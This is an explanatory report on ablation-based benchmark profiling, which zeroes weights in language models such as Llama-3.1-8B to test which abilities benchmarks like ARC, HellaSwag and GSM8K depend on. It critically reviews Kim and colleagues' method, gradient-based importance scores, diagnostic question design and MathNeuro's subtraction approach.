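# Finding out which abilities a benchmark depends on by disabling parts of a language model

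## The question and the background it needs

Ablation-based benchmark profiling is a way to find out which abilities a language model uses to answer a test's questions. Researchers locate the parts of the model that carry one ability, such as arithmetic or recall from a passage, disable them, and measure how far the model's score falls. A large fall suggests that the test depends on that ability. This is useful because people tend to infer what a high score proves from the test's name, which can be wrong.

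Two of the most widely used tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are commonly taken to test reasoning and commonsense, respectively. For ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. One question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine by sight: luster, mass, weight or hardness. A model could answer correctly by knowing what luster is and inferring that a person can see luster but not mass, but it could get the same score by having met the question before.

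Each question in HellaSwag describes an everyday scene and offers four possible endings. In one example from *HellaSwag*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), a woman chases a dog around outside to bathe it, and in the sensible ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time, and the best model the team tested did so 47.3% of the time. Later models score far higher, but they don't always need the scene to pick the right ending. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the scene and gave the models only the four endings. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 picked the right ending for about 84% of the questions with the scene and about 62% without it, where blind guessing would give 25%. Most of the questions have at least one wrong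 ending that makes little sense on its own, so a model can answer many of them correctly by spotting bad writing.

One remedy is to read the questions and judge what they require. Clark and colleagues did this for 100 of the harder ARC questions, sorting them by type of knowledge (definitions, causal processes, experiments) and type of reasoning (comparison, analogy, chaining several facts), but admitted that the sorting was subjective. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) gave proper definitions of the types and used ten annotators. But even careful annotators can only judge what a person would need to answer a question, and models can answer in other ways, as they did with HellaSwag.

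Another remedy is to compare the scores of many models. If reasoning tests measure something distinct from knowledge tests, then two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and often found no such difference among tests of capability. This is good evidence against the benchmarks' labels, but it doesn't show what a particular model is doing when it gets an answer right. Finding that out requires examining the model's internals.

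### Benchmarks, accuracy and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, adds a third element, the phenomenon that the task and scoring rule are meant to measure. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. The task tests more than the phenomenon, because a model must also understand English, follow the instructions and put the answer in the right format. A failure at any of these lowers the score as much as a failure of mathematics.

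Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would give. Chance is 25% with four choices, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model has to write out the answer. On ARC it is 25.02%, because a few questions have three or five options. A score of 40% is therefore well above chance on a four-choice test but below chance on a two-choice test. A model with nothing useful left in it would still get about a quarter of HellaSwag's four-choice questions right, so an ablation can remove only the accuracy above 25%.

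### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, the most important model in this report, has 32 layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in each token's list, and after the last layer the model uses the result to predict the next token.

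A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens: when the model reaches "it" in the sentence about the dog, a head can bring over information from "the dog". The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

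$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top} + b_1)\,V + b_2$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers for one token, $K$ and $V$ are large tables of numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each entry. Neuron number $i$ compares $x$ with its own entries in $K$. The outcome, after $f$, is one number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own entries in $V$ to the output, scaled by that activation. In the standard design the MLPs hold about two-thirds of the numbers in each layer. Llama models have a third table in each MLP, but the idea of a neuron carries over.

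The numbers in $K$ and $V$ are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same whatever text the model reads. Activations vary with the input. Setting a single weight to zero removes one of a neuron's many connections, while setting the neuron's activation to zero disables the whole neuron. An experimenter can also disable an attention head by setting its output to zero.

### Ablation and what one can infer from it

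Ablation means disabling a component, by setting it to zero or replacing its value with another, to see what changes. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) gives a simple example. It uses OLMoE, a model that has 64 interchangeable "experts" in each layer in place of a single MLP. The experimenters zero one expert, leave everything else unchanged, and record the change in accuracy on a test of one grammatical phenomenon. If accuracy falls, the expert was contributing to the model's performance on that phenomenon.

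An ablated model can still write fluently. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025), the central study on this subject, prints a model's answers to a GSM8K problem about how many minutes a woman walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in every hour. The intact model correctly answers 200. With about 1% of its MLP weights set to zero, the model writes an equally fluent and orderly solution, but it multiplies five by the number of minutes in the working day instead of the number of hours, and gets 12,000. When attention weights are zeroed as well, the model gets stuck in an endless loop of multiplications and divisions. Profiling needs errors like the second answer, which looks like the loss of a skill, because the loop provides no information about the model's arithmetic.

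If disabling the parts of a model that serve ability A lowers its score on benchmark B, then B depends on A in that model. The conclusion is limited to that model because two models can answer the same question in different ways. The inference holds only if the experimenters found the right parts, disabled only those parts, and saw a drop larger than noise, and any of these conditions could fail.

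Disabling units can show that a benchmark depends on an ability only if those units serve that ability. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried to find such units with a technique from brain imaging. For reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared a model's activations on ten stories about false beliefs with its activations on ten stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the most active 1% of units and, as controls, equal numbers of random units and of the least active units. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, zeroing the supposedly relevant units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units did the most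 damage. Zeroing units identified with sums also harmed performance on the belief tasks more than zeroing units identified with belief stories. Without the controls, the team could have taken a drop in performance on the belief tasks as evidence that it had found the units for belief reasoning, when zeroing other units did similar damage.

The method assumes that only the parts serving the ability in question were disabled, but even a single component can serve many purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one second-layer attention head from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in total, lowers accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 78.5% to about 1%. Scores on two programming benchmarks fall to zero. Accuracy falls from 55.2% to 22.8% on the harder part of ARC, a school science test, and from 68.0% to 23.2% on the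 general-knowledge test MMLU, both slightly below guessing. A rhyming test is unaffected. An experimenter who found this head while looking for arithmetic and called it an arithmetic component would have concluded that programming and school science depend on arithmetic.

*The drop is larger than noise.* A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For the harder part of ARC, which has 1,172 test questions, Clark and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval around a guessing score at plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. Their best system scored 27.1%, two points above chance, so they rightly declined to say it had beaten guessing. A drop of a point or two after an ablation calls for the same caution. But Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates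 or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where the method comes from

The reasoning is older than computers. In the nineteenth century, the physician Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but still understood speech, and Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but incoherently and understood little. Post-mortem examinations showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. If an injury harms speaking and spares understanding, speaking may have its own machinery, or it may just be easier to disrupt than understanding. The two kinds of patient together rule out the second explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Damage X spares task 1 and harms task 2, while damage Y does the reverse.

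Several groups have recently looked for such patterns in language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies a test battery for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to the output of damaged models. Damage to the MLPs tended to produce vague, formulaic or wandering text, and damage to attention produced a different set of symptoms. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest double dissociation, in a study of 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. When the researchers disabled the neurons most important for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept reasoning correctly. When they disabled the neurons for reasoning about the physical world, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Averaged over all pairs of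 tasks, disabling the neurons important for one task reduced accuracy on the other by 25.9% if both were in the same domain and by 2.5% if they were in different domains. This is a much clearer separation than Jamaa and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were.

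Wang and colleagues searched RoBERTa, a small language model, for neurons whose activations predicted the right label in tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. Adding random noise to these "skill neurons" hurt performance much more than adding noise to randomly chosen neurons. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "skill localization" for the problem of finding the parts of a model behind a skill. The team took a model with extra training on one task and copied about 0.01% of its weights into the original model, which recovered more than 95% of the trained model's performance. This tests whether a small set of weights is enough to add a skill, rather than whether the model does worse without them, as ablation does. When the extra training used AdamW, a common training algorithm, the team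 found such a small set only if they added a penalty on how far the weights could move. Whether a skill can be localized to a small set of weights therefore has to be tested for each model.

Both of those teams started from a task and looked for the parts of the model behind it. Kim and colleagues, who presented their work at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, started instead from ten general abilities. They located the parts behind each ability, then used them to examine benchmarks where the abilities required were in question, including ARC and HellaSwag. They profiled ten benchmarks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and report that most of the benchmarks draw on several abilities. Their procedure for one model is as follows.

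1. Define each ability through a diagnostic dataset, here 2,000 four-choice questions meant to require that ability.
2. Give every MLP weight an importance score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the model's performance on that dataset.
3. Set the highest-scoring 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero. This yields one ablated model for each ability.
4. Run the intact model and the ten ablated models on each benchmark and record the accuracy drops.
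5. Divide each drop by the intact model's margin over the chance level to get an Ability Impact Score, and list a benchmark's ten scores together as its profile.

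## Defining the abilities and writing questions that isolate them

Ablation-based profiling defines an ability as whatever a particular set of questions requires. In Kim and colleagues' work, "deductive reasoning" means the skill needed to answer their deduction questions. If those questions also require another skill, or if a model can answer them in an unintended way, the profile mislabels what a benchmark depends on, and no later step corrects the mistake.

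The table lists the ten abilities, each with an example question the team used. The last column shows where each ability fits in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, from which the team derived its list.

| Ability | Example question (intended answer) | Place in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Light is to dark as truth is to what? (Lie) | Fluid reasoning: induction |
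| Commonsense and causal reasoning | Tom leaves his ice cream in the hot sun. What happens to it? (It melts) | Fluid reasoning, plus knowledge of everyday routines |
| Contextual recall | A passage mentions the Nile in Egypt and the Tiber in Rome. Which river goes with Rome? (Tiber) | Short-term memory |
| Deductive reasoning | Given premises about cats, black animals and calmness, what follows about Whiskers? (Whiskers is calm) | Fluid reasoning: sequential reasoning |
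| Inductive reasoning | Which letter comes next: A, C, E, G? (I) | Fluid reasoning: induction |
| Long-term knowledge recall | What is the capital of Australia? (Canberra) | Long-term retrieval |
| Quantitative reasoning | Alice has 5 apples, gives away 2 and buys 3. How many has she now? (6) | Quantitative knowledge, plus fluid reasoning with numbers |
| Semantic relationship comprehension | Alice is Bob's mother, and Bob is Charlie's teacher. Who is Alice to Charlie? (His grandmother) | Comprehension-knowledge |
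| Spatial and geometrical reasoning | A triangle is left of a square, and a circle is above the triangle. What is directly below the circle? (Triangle) | Visual processing |
| Temporal reasoning | John's and Mary's meetings start at different times. Whose ends later? (John's) | Fluid reasoning: sequencing |

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The model is named after three psychologists and is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, a single ability, or factor, may explain both scores. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 datasets of this kind, which gave the model its layered form. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes the current version as having general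 ability at the top, about eight broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. Psychologists are still revising the scheme, and have since split long-term retrieval, where Kim and colleagues put factual recall, into two abilities. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recommends speaking of a family of theories instead of one.

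People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Kim and colleagues therefore want each dataset to depend on its target ability more than on any other, rather than on that ability alone. They welcome some overlap because real tasks mix skills.

That is a sensible way to describe people, but it makes an ablation harder to interpret. If the deduction questions and the temporal questions rely on the same weights, disabling the weights for either ability does the same damage, and the profile lists one measurement under two names. This could happen often, because six of the ten abilities in the table belong at least partly to fluid reasoning, and analogical and inductive reasoning have exactly the same place in the theory. Based on the theory alone, we should expect fewer than ten independent entries in a profile.

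### Writing 20,000 questions and checking them

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote all the questions, 2,000 for each ability. For each type of question, the team gave the model examples like the ones in the table and asked it to write a new one, a method called few-shot prompting.

An appendix to the paper defines the questions more strictly, as spatial puzzles on a three-by-three grid, word problems with at least one irrelevant number, sequences of five elements, and trivia about obscure entities from the database Wikidata. The example questions don't fit this description. The problem about Alice's apples has no irrelevant number, the letter sequence has four elements, and Canberra is well known.

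It matters which account is right because a program that fills in a template can compute the correct answer, while a language model that imitates an example can copy any mistake in it. In one of the examples, Bob is Charlie's teacher, but the answer key describes Bob's mother as "His grandmother". The correct answer is "Not related", which is one of the four options. If o4-mini repeated this error, a model could be marked correct on some of the questions meant to test relationships by reacting to the word "mother" and ignoring the relationship.

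To validate the datasets, the team recruited ten unpaid volunteers through an internal mailing list. The volunteers, whom the paper calls domain specialists, were postgraduate students or early-career researchers aged 21 to 29. Each saw 50 questions, five per ability, along with the answers and definitions of the ten abilities, and chose the ability that best matched each question. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, with rates for individual abilities ranging from 74% to 100%.

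With ten volunteers and five questions each, every ability rests on 50 judgements. For the lowest figure, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{50}} \approx 0.062,$$

or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 86%. Even this assumes that the 50 judgements are independent, and they may not be, since a volunteer who misunderstands one definition will probably mislabel several questions. The paper doesn't identify the ability that scored 74%, so a reader can't tell which column of the profiles to trust least.

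The main weakness is that the volunteers had an easy task, which a larger sample would not fix. A person can recognize "light is to dark as truth is to what?" as an analogy without solving it. The volunteers' labels show that the ten datasets look different from one another and that each appears to test its intended ability. Psychologists call this "face validity", and Kim and colleagues claim only that.

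Recognising the intended skill is also no evidence that a model uses it. In the contextual recall example, the model is supposed to find the river in the passage, but a model trained on text about Rome can answer "Tiber" without the passage. The question then tests long-term knowledge, which is supposed to be a different ability. Chizhov and colleagues' test of HellaSwag would be useful here. It would involve deleting the passage, or the first half of the analogy, and counting how many questions the model still gets right. Kim and colleagues report no such test.

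### One format for ten abilities

All 20,000 questions are multiple choice, so on any subject a model has to compare four options, choose one and give it in the expected form. Some components presumably help with this on all ten datasets. A search for the most important weights could therefore find the same components ten times and label them as ten different abilities. Disabling "spatial reasoning" would then also damage the model's handling of multiple choice, and its ARC score would fall even if no ARC question involved spatial reasoning.

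Kim and colleagues answer the general worry about overlap by saying the abilities correspond to distinct clusters of weights, but they give no figures for how much the ten sets of weights overlap. They also point out that three different models produce similar profiles, but all three answered the same multiple-choice questions, so the question format could also have produced the similarity.

A dataset doesn't have to use a fixed format. For *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 750 questions from five existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o break each into a chain of subquestions with short written answers. Three annotators removed incoherent chains and corrected the ability labels. People also settled disputes about the answers, which the volunteers in Kim and colleagues' study were not asked to do. After this review, 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions remained.

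Written answers remove the multiple-choice problem, but the order of the steps creates another. The chains run from gathering information to reaching a decision, so a component that tracks progress through a solution could be mistaken for a decision-making component. Ma and colleagues also concede that giving each subquestion one label is a simplification, because a single step may draw on several functions. Their list of eight functions differs from Kim and colleagues' list. It includes grammar and decision-making but has no separate entries for analogy, space or time.

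### Minimal pairs

The main alternative is to write pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. Han and colleagues used such minimal pairs throughout their 46-task study, including 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The experimenter runs both questions through the model and looks for neurons whose activations differ. A neuron that responds only to the question being a sum, or to the answer being a number, is equally active both times, so the comparison excludes it. The neurons that remain should have something to do with working out the particular answer. This controls for topic and format, including multiple choice if both versions use it, without anyone having to identify the components that handle them.

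The same method works for grammar ("the actress stands" versus "the actresses stand"), code (return item 4 of a list versus return item 1) and emotions (Ali has just won a competition versus Ali has just lost it). The two items in each of these pairs differ much less than the whole stories that Jamaa and colleagues contrasted.

But minimal pairs limit what one can study. A small edit has to change the answer, and the two versions must have the same number of tokens so that the experimenter can compare them position by position. The model also has to answer both versions correctly. Han and colleagues kept a task for a given model only if the model got both versions right on at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. One of their models met this threshold on only 35 of the 46 tasks, and the much smaller models that Kim and colleagues profiled might well meet it on fewer.

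The method also works best with short answers. Han and colleagues measured activations at the last token before the answer, so in their code tasks the model states what a short function returns. When a model writes a function or works through a word problem over several lines, there is no single point at which the answer changes. Benchmarks such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval require this kind of longer work.

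For everyday knowledge, even the pairs are less closely matched. In a task about whether surfaces absorb or reflect light, one version points a flashlight at charcoal and the other points it at a steel knife. Comparing the two no longer cancels out the subject matter, because a neuron that responds to kitchen utensils will also respond differently to each version.

A minimal pair can also cancel out the ability it is meant to isolate. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" The model has to make the same deduction both times, so the neurons that carry it out may show no difference. The comparison could pick out neurons that deal with the words "right" and "wrong" instead. Changing a premise would be a better test of deduction. Whoever writes a minimal pair still has to decide which part of the problem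 exercises the ability, and they can get this wrong.

### Whether human categories suit a model

Both approaches begin with categories devised for people. Kim and colleagues justify this by arguing that people judge models in those terms. When someone claims that ARC measures reasoning, they mean "reasoning" in the ordinary human sense, so a test of the claim has to use the word in that sense too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) relies even more heavily on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, using it to score how close an AI system comes to a well-educated adult.

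There is also some evidence from inside models. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks only by how many important neurons they shared, and compared the groups with four domains known from brain research: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.78. Grouping the tasks by similar wording scored at most 0.39, so shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the match. But these domains are far broader than Kim and colleagues' abilities. Arithmetic, logic and number sequences all count as formal reasoning, so the result does little to justify treating deduction, induction and arithmetic as three separate abilities.

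Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to interpreting models through human tests at all. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Part of their case concerns tests that psychologists have calibrated on a human population, and this applies less to Kim and colleagues, who created new questions. The rest applies fully, since the trait itself may not exist in a model in the same form. They propose checking for measurement invariance, which requires

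$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the underlying ability, $g$ for the group that the test-taker belongs to, and $F$ for the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, a person and a model with equal deductive ability should have the same chance of getting each deduction question right. Nobody can check this for the ten diagnostic datasets without human answers, and the volunteers didn't supply any, because they saw the answers in advance.

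A more basic difficulty is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes how people differ from one another, whereas ablation looks for parts within a single model. A factor can explain why some people outscore others without being a part of anyone's mind. According to *How do we measure attention?*, it is unclear how the factors relate to the processes that cognitive psychologists study, and attention has no broad factor of its own. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) analyses intelligence tests as a network of linked scores, without presuming that hidden abilities lie behind them. If it is doubtful that the factors are parts of a human mind, there is little reason to assume that they are parts of a language model.

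Factor analysis of the models' own scores doesn't recover the human scheme either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers expected Cattell-Horn-Carroll factors but found one factor that affected every benchmark and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as 40% to 60%. This is weaker evidence against separate abilities than it seems because, as Krakauer notes, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which by itself makes all the scores rise together. A model could have entirely separate components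 for arithmetic and grammar and still fit this pattern.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, offer a more specific test, using 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the same size range that Kim and colleagues studied. If mathematics is one ability in these models, two mathematics tests should rank them similarly. GSM8K and a harder test called MATH do, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Among commonsense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, also rank the models similarly, but their correlations with SIQA, which covers social situations, are only 0.20 and 0.06. "Commonsense" may therefore be several abilities in models of this size, and the components that a search finds will depend on which one the question writer had in mind.

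*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) derives skills from models' scores instead of using the human list. This avoids forcing models into human categories, but a skill derived from benchmark scores can't serve as an independent check on what those benchmarks measure. Separately written questions, despite their faults, are still the better starting point for that check.

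## Locating the components that carry an ability

The direct way to find the weights behind an ability is to set one weight to zero, retest the model on all 2,000 diagnostic questions, record how much worse it does, restore the weight, and repeat for every other weight. Llama-3.1-8B has about 5.6 billion MLP weights, so this would take about 5.6 billion rounds of testing for each ability. Researchers instead estimate the effect of removing each weight.

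### Gradient times weight

Kim and colleagues base their estimate on the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the correct answers a higher probability. The gradient for each weight is how quickly the loss changes as that weight increases slightly. A single calculation, called a backward pass, finds the gradients for every weight in the model and takes a few times as much computation as running the questions once.

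If the loss followed a straight line, its slope would predict the effect of any change to the weight, large or small. Setting a weight $\theta_j$ to zero means changing it by $-\theta_j$, so the predicted change in the loss $L$ is

$$L(\theta_j = 0) - L(\theta) \approx -\theta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Kim and colleagues drop the sign. Their importance score for weight $j$ and ability $a$ is

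$$I_j^a = \left|\frac{\partial L(D_a, \theta)}{\partial \theta_j}\cdot \theta_j\right|,$$

where $D_a$ is the diagnostic dataset for that ability.

An example with three invented weights shows how the score works and how it can fail. The curvature column gives the rate at which the slope changes, which a straight-line approximation leaves out.

| Weight | Value | Slope | Importance score | Curvature | Change in loss, including curvature |
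|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | +0.225 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.3 | +0.58 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.0 | +0.065 |

The score ranks A first, then C, then B. C has the steepest slope but is so small that removing it changes little. For A and C the estimate is nearly right. The last column uses a more accurate formula, which *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives for a single weight $w$:

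$$-w\,\frac{dL}{dw} + \frac{w^2}{2}\,\frac{d^2L}{dw^2}.$$

With the second term included, B is by far the most important of the three. B is near the bottom of a valley in its loss curve, where the slope is close to zero. A small change to B therefore barely affects the loss, but setting B to zero raises it a lot.

Training tends to leave weights in this position, because it lowers the loss until the slopes are nearly flat. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) even drops the slope term from one of its derivations and keeps only the curvature. But *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that the slopes are flat only for text like the training data, and on other text they still carry information. Using newly written diagnostic questions therefore helps, but a question that the model answers with near certainty still produces almost no slope in any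 weight, because there is hardly any loss left to reduce. If the model is nearly certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, asking for the capital adds almost nothing to the scores for factual recall, which come mostly from questions that are hard for the model.

Dropping the sign causes a different problem, which is that harmful weights can score as high as helpful ones. A weight whose removal would lower the loss by 0.2 gets the same score as one whose removal would raise it by 0.2. The weights that Kim and colleagues zero for deduction can therefore include some that were making the model worse at deduction.

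The score was originally used for pruning, which means making a network smaller by deleting parts it can do without. Ignoring the sign made more sense there, because the aim was to find parts whose removal would neither help nor hurt. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, tested a squared version of the score, which ranks single weights in the same order. On image-recognition networks, it had a correlation of more than 93% with a reliable estimate of true importance.

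That strongly supports using the score for pruning, but profiling uses it differently. Molchanov and colleagues scored whole filters, the counterpart of neurons in an image network, and deleted the least important ones. They usually removed about 2% of the filters at a time and then updated the scores, because a filter's contribution changed as others were removed. Kim and colleagues score single weights and remove the most important ones, about 58 million of them in Llama-3.1-8B, all at once. Each weight's score estimates the effect of removing that weight alone. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may leave performance unchanged, so the weights in both get low scores, even though the model needs at least one of them.

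### Fine-tuning and the choice of 1.024%

Kim and colleagues get their gradients by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the diagnostic dataset. Each training step computes the gradients and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The team uses the gradients but discards the fine-tuned model, and zeroes the chosen weights in the original. If they zeroed weights in the fine-tuned model instead, the comparison would be unfair because the ablated model would have had extra training that the intact model had not.

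They say they fine-tuned the model to make the gradient estimates accurate, but a backward pass through the original model would also produce gradients, without any training. Once training begins, the gradients belong to a slightly different model, and *MoreauPruner* warns that gradient scores are sensitive to small changes in the weights. How much this matters depends on how long they trained, how large the weight changes were and how they combined the gradients from different steps. Their three-sentence description of the fine-tuning covers none of this.

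After scoring the weights, the team tried zeroing from 0.001% to 4.096% of the MLP weights, presumably doubling the amount each time, and chose 1.024%. The team reports that this was the smallest amount that produced a clear signal specific to each ability without needlessly damaging others. It left the attention weights alone because zeroing those too made the model incoherent.

This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it weakens the later claim that the profiles are distinct. If the team picked the amount at which the abilities looked most distinct, the published profiles are distinct partly because of that choice. The paper's full table of scores covers only 1.024%, so a reader can't check whether the benchmarks would depend on the same abilities at 0.512% or 2.048%.

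Using one percentage for all ten abilities also assumes that each uses the same share of the model's weights. If recalling facts uses far more weights than continuing a number sequence, the same cutoff removes a small part of factual recall but all of the number-sequence ability, along with some unrelated weights. The benchmarks would then seem to depend less on factual recall than they do.

Scoring the weights for one ability takes little computation by the standards of the field. It takes about 25 minutes on eight A100s, a type of chip common in AI research, which is equivalent to a little over three hours on a single chip.

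### Weights that matter for everything

The most serious weakness is that a weight can rank high for an ability because it matters for everything. Some of these weights probably handle the shared multiple-choice format. Others probably help the model parse English, which lowers the loss on all ten diagnostic datasets. The formula doesn't compare datasets, so it can't separate these weights from specialized ones.

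In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), another group found weights of this kind using nearly the same score. They multiplied each weight by its accumulated gradient, separately for each of three languages. They treated the weights that ranked high for all three as a shared core, while other weights ranked high for only one language. Zeroing the weights specific to one language did more selective damage than zeroing the core. A search using only one language could not have separated the two kinds of weight.

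Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used a similar comparison to isolate mathematics. Their method, MathNeuro, scores every weight once on mathematics problems and once on other text, then keeps only the weights that rank high for mathematics and not for the other text. The score for the weight that connects input $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

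where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the tokens of the text. A connection thus counts as important if it is strong and carries a strong signal. Computing this requires only running the model, with no gradients. The formula comes from Wanda, a pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights, whereas MathNeuro looks for the highest.

The procedure has three steps.

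1. Add up each weight's scores over a sample of mathematics problems, and separately over a sample of other text.
2. In each layer, list the top $K$% of weights for mathematics and the top $K$% for the other text.
3. Remove from the mathematics list every weight that is also on the other list.

If weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 top the list for mathematics, and weights 2, 3, 4 and 7 top the list for reading, only weight 1 remains. In symbols,

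$$T_{\text{math}} = \mathrm{TopK}_{\text{math}} \setminus \mathrm{TopK}_{\text{non-math}}.$$

The team tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. The largest was the 8B Llama model that Kim and colleagues later profiled. The mathematics came from GSM8K, and the other text came from either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension test. The team scored the weights on 500 examples from each dataset, zeroed the weights that remained after the subtraction and measured accuracy on all three tests. It did this five times per model, with different random examples each time.

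Zeroing these weights nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems. Accuracy on RACE and MMLU also fell, but only about as much as when the team zeroed an equal number of random weights. Using the same score without the subtraction destroyed performance on everything. The team also tried LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active on each kind of text, but the results varied greatly from model to model.

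So the result depended on the subtraction. In the smallest Llama model, the team started with the top 15% of weights for mathematics and was left with less than 2% of the model's weights, so more than four-fifths of the list also ranked high for the other text. This is partly because the score includes a weight's size, $|W_{ij}|$, which is the same whatever text the model reads, so large weights tend to rank high for every task. Kim and colleagues' score also includes weight size, but they subtract nothing.

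For each model, the team tried eight values of $K$ from 0.01% to 15% and reported the one that worked best, which favors the method. The best value was 15% for the smallest Llama model and 1% for the largest. The team then repeated the experiment on the harder MATH problems, using the values chosen for GSM8K, and got the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of $K$.

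It is harder to know what the remaining weights do. The models answered GSM8K by writing out their reasoning, while RACE and MMLU are multiple choice. Weights that help a model write a long chain of steps would therefore rank high for GSM8K and could remain after the subtraction, even if they aren't specific to numbers. One of the team's sample outputs fits this explanation: the ablated model's answer to a GSM8K problem was incoherent rather than just wrong. But the same ablation also ruined performance on MathQA, which is multiple choice, and mostly spared three other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Losing the ability to write long answers can't explain that difference, so the weights probably do contribute to mathematical ability.

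The method was also stable. With 100 or more examples, two separate random samples produced sets of weights that were about 95% the same. A single example from each dataset was enough to remove most of a model's mathematical ability, though it harmed performance on other tasks more than larger samples did.

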